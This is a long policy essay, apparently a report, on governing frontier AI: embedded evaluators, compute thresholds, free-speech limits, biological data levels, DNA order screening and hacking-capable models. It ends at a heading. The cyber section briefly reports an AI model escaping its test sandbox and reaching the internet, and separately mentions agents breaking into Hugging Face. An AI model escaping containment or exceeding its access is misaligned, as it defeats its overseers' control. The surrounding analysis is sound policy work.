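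Employees can reveal things that chips don't record, such as what data a model was trained on or whether a manager ignored a test result. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report catastrophic dangers, but its main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team may have to rely on other laws.

Many employees are worried enough to speak publicly. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A regulator can do little with an accusation so general. A prescriptive rule would make whistleblowers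 more useful, because an inspector can check a report that a company trained a model on forbidden data.

Most experts in one survey agreed that these methods would be effective. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that sharing reports of incidents and security threats would be effective, 62 to 87 percent said the same of outside audits before release, and 66 to 75 percent of protecting whistleblowers.

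The survey also covered thresholds, set by a third party, that would immediately halt development or release if crossed. Of the four measures, this is the closest to a high-risk zone, and 51 to 78 percent of the experts thought it would work. Almost all of them considered all four measures technically feasible. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, so the results are little help in judging whether a regulator could catch a company that cheats. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry.

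### Inspectors inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

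He considers this step the key to verifying any agreement to slow down. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. That coordination could start with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

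The evaluators would get desks and access badges (Ough, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, 2026) and could publish their main findings, including what access they had been refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to admit evaluators with employee-level access too. He backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing AI development didn't mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Later that month he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

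The case for working inside the company is that outsiders have usually tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the failure of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model it uses internally. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do this kind of work itself, but the argument is sound, since inspectors need to see development to check compliance with a rule against developing something.

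Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October the company began admitting a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models.

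The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster.

METR was still free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it partly disagreed with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of a disagreement that the company's own report would not have revealed, but it has to take much of the evidence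 on trust.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under agreed rules for publication and for settling disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

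The comparison with banking exaggerates the evaluators' power. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar, told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators can only investigate and report. If a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore them, Hill thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department. She adds that even bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, often amid complaints that they had grown too close to the banks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed her comments in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

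A legislature could fix much of this by empowering a regulator to choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry and stop a project when they find a violation. Both companies say they want some legislation. In November, Amodei proposed a law requiring embedded evaluators, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory outside safety reviews. But even under such a law, embedded evaluators could check only the companies where they work.

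### *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they later decided they had to.

He starts from a draft international agreement by Scher and co-authors. Under it, states would forbid training above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that would make the threshold less effective, such as work on more efficient training. Rival states would be allowed to verify their compliance.

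This plan concentrates on training because a finished model is much harder to contain. By Barnett's figures, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. If governments act before a catastrophically dangerous model exists, people can keep using existing models, whereas acting later would also require governments to monitor inference, even on small clusters.

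Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint more expensive or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Defeat of chip monitoring |
| Compute threshold | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer reasoning | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of research limits | |
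| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

More efficient algorithms are the clearest threat to a compute threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, developers could train an equally capable one with 100 chips after about six years at the slow rate, or about 20 months at the fast rate. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

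For now he recommends that governments prepare by tracing existing chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power remotely instead of owning chips. They would also limit the spread of chip-making equipment, require developers to report on their models' capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals, above all between the United States and China.

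The argument for keeping records now is convincing, because a register of chips costs little and would be hard to reconstruct later. Barnett's claim that his proposals as a whole impose relatively small costs is more doubtful, because steering small buyers towards rented computing would give a few cloud companies more power over everybody else's work. He also gives no probabilities for his 15 developments, and says nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that waiting another year would be too late.

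Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model very broadly, to include any model that someone could modify to help develop a directly harmful one. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors was already the main cause of faster progress. If today's models meet Barnett's definition, it is already too late for governments to adopt the easier version of his plan, in which people keep using existing models without monitoring.

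### Whether a ban only moves the work

Opponents of bans often argue that the forbidden work would move abroad, underground or into open-weight models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He could be right even though a halt would hurt his company.

A ban can reduce harm even if some of the forbidden projects move elsewhere. Suppose 30 percent of them continue, and weaker safeguards make each one twice as dangerous. The ban still removes 40 percent of the expected harm. If 60 percent continue, the expected harm rises by 20 percent. The ban makes things worse only when the share of projects that continue, multiplied by how many times as dangerous they become, exceeds 1.

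The best evidence on companies moving work abroad comes from chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded partly by using chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, suppliers need to know who will use the chips.

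The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Work did move in response to the earlier controls, and the US government took four years to close the gap. But moving is difficult, and a government that controls the chips can make it harder. Amodei himself wants to keep the export controls.

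A large project is difficult to hide because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of power and staff with rare skills. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a secret state programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. A company operating in secret would also lose most of its customers and investors. These obstacles would not stop a small group from training a specialised model on 29 chips.

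A national ban might also leave foreign open-weight models as the most capable available. They are now some months behind the best closed models. In Amazon's own test, its new open-weight model Ergo passed 65 percent of coding tasks, against 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If only American companies had to stop, open-weight developers elsewhere might reach the forbidden capability within a year.

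If the leaders stopped, the developers behind them might take longer to catch up than the present lag suggests, because they learn from the leaders' publications and train on the answers of the leaders' models. But researchers and investors might move from companies that stopped to those that didn't, which would shorten the delay. Even a few months' delay can give defenders time to prepare, but it won't contain a capability permanently.

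Displacement is therefore a strong objection to a national ban on small models but a much weaker one to limits on the largest training runs, at least while chips remain scarce and traceable.

### Free speech and scientific freedom

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and treated posting the source code online as an export. Foreign companies sold strong encryption anyway. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued in court that the licence was a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before anyone hears it. The First Amendment makes such restraints very hard to justify.

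A panel of appeals judges agreed with Bernstein in 1999. The court withdrew that decision in order to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

That protection has limits. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Such a restriction must serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

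Supporters of limits on open-weight models can argue that weights resemble the DVD program, since people can hardly read them and mostly run them. Opponents can reply that a language model produces words, and that a ban on models that explain how to make viruses singles out a subject. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government would have to prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive measure would work. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, so the argument would be about whether the ban was narrow enough and whether it would help.

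Scientific papers have stronger protection than weights. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information. American courts will evidently consider blocking publication in an extreme case, but they can't restore secrecy once the information is public.

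A ban on large training runs is easier to defend, because training a model is an activity that uses chips and electricity, and everyone stays free to discuss the ideas behind it. The limits in Barnett's plan on research into efficient training would be harder to defend, because they could cover mathematics on a whiteboard. He leaves their exact scope open.

Even reporting duties can raise free-speech problems. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report the number of chips or the date of an incident is legally safer, because companies would be disclosing plain facts rather than their opinions on a disputed subject.

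The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but it allows limits that are necessary and proportionate. A ban on a few hazardous experiments or datasets would meet that standard more easily than a general restriction on AI research.

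## Biological models and data

Many researchers think the case for separate, strict rules is strongest in biology. Limits on computing power do little here, because a few dozen chips can train a specialised model. The leading proposals therefore focus on made-to-order DNA and data about dangerous viruses, both of which are harder to obtain.

### Two kinds of model

Specialised biological models learn from data about the molecules of living things, such as DNA and proteins. DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Genomic models such as Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute in California and its partners, learn to predict the next letter of a genome, much as language models learn to predict the next word. In doing so, they learn patterns such as which mutations a gene is likely to tolerate. Other models predict a protein's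 shape or propose new proteins. Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that these tools can supply insights that once took years of laboratory work.

A general chatbot learns mostly from text and can explain a scientific paper, plan a project or suggest why an experiment failed. The usual worry about chatbots is that they could let many more people do what only experts can do now. Specialised models raise the worry that existing experts could use them to make something worse than nature has produced. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that this may soon be possible.

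There is some evidence that AI models can design whole viruses. In 2025 researchers used such models to create 16 new viruses, several of which were more infectious than their natural templates, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025). These viruses infect only bacteria, so they were no danger to people. An attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

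The difference between the two kinds of model is shrinking, because general AI agents can now operate specialised models. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, considers the risks of this combination. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model with its filters for hazardous biological requests switched off. The model was very good at reproducing published biological tools and carrying out protein-design work. Someone who couldn't use a specialised model might therefore get an agent to use it for them.

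### Why biology is a strong candidate

A contagious pathogen could kill millions of people in countries that had no say in the research. Nobody could recall it, and no laboratory could pay for the damage. Existing AI law also leaves a gap, because the American state laws cover only general-purpose models. The dangerous work is unusually easy to separate from the rest. Most biologists, such as those designing enzymes for detergent, have no use for data on what makes a human virus more contagious.

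Few developers have adopted safeguards voluntarily. In 2025 the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of biological tools, the forerunner of RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest-risk group, eight of which were fully open. In a broader survey the same year, Epoch AI found that only about 3 percent of 375 biological models had any safeguards. A high rating means that someone could misuse the tool, not that anyone has, but a developer can't add controls to copies that people have already downloaded.

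Rules are harder to enforce in biology. A rule about models would have to cover many university groups and small companies, many of them working below even the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models. Data is a better target for rules because computing and coding help keep getting cheaper, while new measurements of how viruses behave still require expensive experiments by trained people.

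### Five levels of data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments restrict access to a narrow part of biological data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who would get access |
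|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Users of a managed system that logs what they do |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
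| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users who have passed screening beforehand, under the closest monitoring |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that passed a check could leave. Researchers in England already study patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. The operator could also stop people from removing the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. Training a large model inside such an environment would require far more computing power than existing ones usually have.

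Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The rules would also bind privately funded laboratories, unlike the policies on gain-of-function research.

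The levels would apply only to new data, so scientists would not have to attempt the hopeless task of recalling what is already on the internet. But level 1 would add little protection at first, because public databases already hold a great many viral sequences. The restrictions would probably matter most at levels 3 and 4, where future experiments could produce much more detailed data than anyone has now.

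The definitions still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a germ more infectious, because people answer this vague question differently. Yet they define their own levels by what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They recognise that the board would have to replace this wording with lists of particular virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Without those lists, it is impossible to tell how many projects the rules would cover.

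More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. This is good evidence that the idea has support among scientists, but it isn't an endorsement of these five levels.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's related plan sorts the tools into tiers instead. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the two approaches and treats them as complementary. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can check each user, as the Initiative's plan recommends. Controls on data can also affect models that others build later, including those whose developers would refuse to check users.

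### Whether leaving data out works

The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, including all that infect people, out of its training data. The model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left out viral proteins and also saw noticeably worse results on tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues cite both cases as early evidence that a model's abilities depend closely on the kind of data it was trained on.

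*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is a more controlled test, although it concerns language models. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents about hazardous biology removed. To find those documents, they searched for suspicious terms and then used a small classifier model to screen the matching documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

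The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to undo the effect of the filtering by training the models for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on biological-threat text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the original training.

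These results suggest that exclusion requires few resources and is fairly durable, but they come from small models. Knowledge tests also only roughly measure how much a model would help someone in practice, and a much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data. Exclusion can't fully protect an open-weight model either, because people with a copy can supply the missing information themselves. It therefore works best when that information is hard to get, and the data levels are meant to restrict access to it.

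The levels also depend on a scientific assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues expect data about what viruses do to be more dangerous than their genetic sequences alone, because it is hard to predict from a genome how a virus will behave in a living body. They note that some models already predict certain properties from sequences, and they would revise the levels if this worked broadly. Broad success at such prediction would weaken the whole proposal, because the sequences are already public.

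For now, developers decide for themselves which data to leave out of training. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some make their best guess. One developer's caution also doesn't stop a careless developer from training on risky data. A common list would help even if governments never made it compulsory, because developers could use it when choosing their training data.

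### What scientists could lose

Open data lets biologists check each other's work and combine results that would mean little separately. It also lets a student in a poor country use the same genomes as a professor at Harvard. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes federal guidance that treats research data as a public good but still requires protection for sensitive material.

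*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the most concrete objection. Its author, a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the proposal, asks how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the new virus's genome online, and laboratories around the world began designing tests and vaccines almost immediately. Much of the later data, on how the virus spread and escaped antibodies, seems to belong in level 3 or 4.

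Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, continuing outbreak. This answers most of the objection if someone can lift them within days, before it is clear how serious the outbreak is. The exemption doesn't help with research done between outbreaks. The designers of COVID-19 vaccines drew on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses, and scientists doing such work in future would need permission to use some of their data.

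NIH already controls access to human genetic data, and its committees can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible. The new proposal guarantees deadlines and appeals in response to these problems. Those guarantees and the secure computers would cost money, and Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories could comply. If Congress passed the restrictions without the funding, the smallest groups would suffer most.

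The burden would fall mainly on virologists, including those who develop vaccines and treatments. Level 3 covers data on how viruses resist medicines, which drug designers want. Pannu replies that legitimate researchers should have this data, but that nobody should post it where anonymous users can download it. Established laboratories would then lose some time and convenience, but newcomers and scientists in countries without an approved institution could lose access altogether.

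Supporters of data restrictions also expect some gains for science. If access to the most hazardous data were restricted, developers could release biological models openly with less worry about how people might retrain them. Common standards for labelling data could improve the models. These gains are plausible, but nobody has measured them or the drawbacks of the restrictions.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about scope. Yassif says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend to other biological data. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that excessive rules could slow American biomedicine and that weak ones could permit a catastrophe. Starting with levels 3 and 4 would be a reasonable compromise, because the potential harm is greatest there and the fewest scientists would need permission. Governments could restrict level 1 later if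 experiments showed that sequences alone were dangerous enough to justify it.

### A general model that designs proteins

A law about "biological models" requires officials to tell which models are biological. This became harder on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary computer code.

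In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five target proteins, a common first step towards a drug. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences for the designs and helped choose which to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (about 11 percent) bound their targets, including at least one for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on which targets are chosen and how a laboratory tests for binding.

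In a second experiment, GPT-6 redesigned the binding parts of six existing nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets. For five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still worked. On a computer benchmark, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

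These results are a serious problem for a boundary based on the type of model. The 2023 order's special threshold for biological models would not have covered GPT-6. A rule covering every model that can design proteins would be too broad, because it would bring the leading general models and a great deal of ordinary drug research into the zone. The results don't mean that GPT-6 can design a dangerous virus. A protein that sticks to one target is far simpler than a virus, which has to enter cells, copy itself and spread between people.

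A rule based on data works better than one based on the type of model, because it applies whatever the developer is building. OpenAI would need the same approval for level 4 data as a university team building a small viral model. However, the rule would have to cover written material as well as databases, since general models learn from scientific papers that may report the same findings. Governments would still need to test the most capable general models, in case they acquire a dangerous ability without the restricted data.

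### Screening DNA orders

Someone has to turn a design into physical material, whatever model produced it. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call screening the key point for intercepting misuse. They cite a 2006 case in which someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate checks.

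Screening has advantages over restricting models or data. It works against designs from any source, including open-weight models, leaves scientists free to study and publish, and affects a fairly small industry. But screening can't stop someone who already has a dangerous germ, and software that looks for known sequences may miss a new design with the same effect. Data controls are most useful against such designs, so governments have reason to adopt them alongside screening.

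The United States has the strictest policy in force, though it doesn't cover everyone. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, people who receive federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, a federal standards agency, will test the screening software. The policy also bars benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, from running jobs that verified software hasn't authorised.

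An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories and individuals don't have to follow these rules, and they carry out an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. That figure understates how serious the gap is, because a malicious buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Suppliers with only private customers also have little reason to pay for screening when their competitors don't.

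Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close the gap. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in rules for another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, and their companies would have to do the screening. Those manufacturers would also benefit from a law that bound cheaper rivals.

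The European Commission proposed broader rules in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to carry out screening, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. In June 2026 ministers agreed their position on a companion directive (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026), but the screening rules are in the main act.

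The UK has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology. None of the three yet has a law in force that requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

Screening is even patchier elsewhere. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without saying so. A law covering the whole American market would reach many of these suppliers, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such a law could reduce the risk from roughly half of the world's orders. Screening of the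 other half would still depend on foreign governments and suppliers' own choices.

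## Models that can attack computer systems

Computer security has no dividing line like the one in biology, where a rule can restrict data on dangerous viruses and leave most of the field alone. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a program first has to find it, and often proves that it is serious by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. A criminal does largely the same work, but then attacks, while the engineer tells the software's maker. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that a model able to help hospitals and banks patch their systems could also help someone shut down the hospitals and freeze payments.

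A law that kept models from learning to attack computer systems would also take that skill away from defenders. Such a law would be hard to write, because the skill depends heavily on general programming ability, which nearly every developer wants its models to have. Companies and governments have therefore focused on who may use the strongest models.

### What the models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, as Particle News' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* reports. One flaw had been in the operating system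 OpenBSD for 27 years, and another in the video software FFmpeg for 16.

A researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to escape from an isolated test system and send a message. It did so, then also worked out a way to reach the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym, in which a model tries to break into software through a known flaw. Based on the figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), at least one of its models had produced a correct answer to 700 of the 898 tasks by July 2026.

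These are the companies' own results, and Anthropic benefits if people think its model is exceptional. But a list of flaws is fairly hard to exaggerate, because the people who maintain the software can check each one. The US government has ordered its own tests, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the process will be classified, so outsiders won't be able to compare the results.

### Access for vetted users

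Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Participants may use the model for defensive work and are to share what they learn, according to ITPro's *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. In June it expanded the programme from about 50 partners to about 200 in more than 15 countries. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get access (9to5Mac, 2026).

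OpenAI offers several levels of access. According to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity by ordinary users and may also interrupt honest security work. Security teams that need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme, but they are still forbidden to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Organisations have to identify themselves and describe their professional use, though OpenAI acknowledges in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that these checks won't prevent all misuse.

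Vetted access should do much better than a ban under Anderljung and Hazell's test, which compares the harm a restriction prevents with the benefit it removes. Vetting keeps out most strangers while letting many of the largest defenders keep the tool. The results so far are hard to judge, because Anthropic's figure counts flaws the model found. Somebody still has to write a fix for each one, and every user has to install it. A small hospital outside the programme depends on its suppliers to do this.

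A company can also end a voluntary limit whenever it wants. Anthropic said in April that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of that class at scale, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns*. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

### From a voluntary process to an export ban

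President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for "covered frontier models", which are models that show particularly advanced hacking ability in classified tests. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order never defines a trusted partner.

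Ten days later, the government imposed a compulsory limit by placing export controls on Fable 5, which had been on the market for three days, and on Mythos 5. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as aimed at foreign use, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*.

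No published threshold triggered the ban. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes it to general concerns about technologies essential to national security and to a dispute over a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A developer reading the executive order on 2 June could not have predicted the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel over military uses of its models. It also notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

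A limit based on nationality is also poorly suited to this danger. Hospitals in France and Ohio may run the same software, so a French engineer who finds a flaw in it protects both.

Later in June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to users the federal government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it did so under pressure from the administration and said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". In August officials finished the framework for covered models but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

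The framework also does not restrict open-weight models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, so it has little influence over Chinese developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

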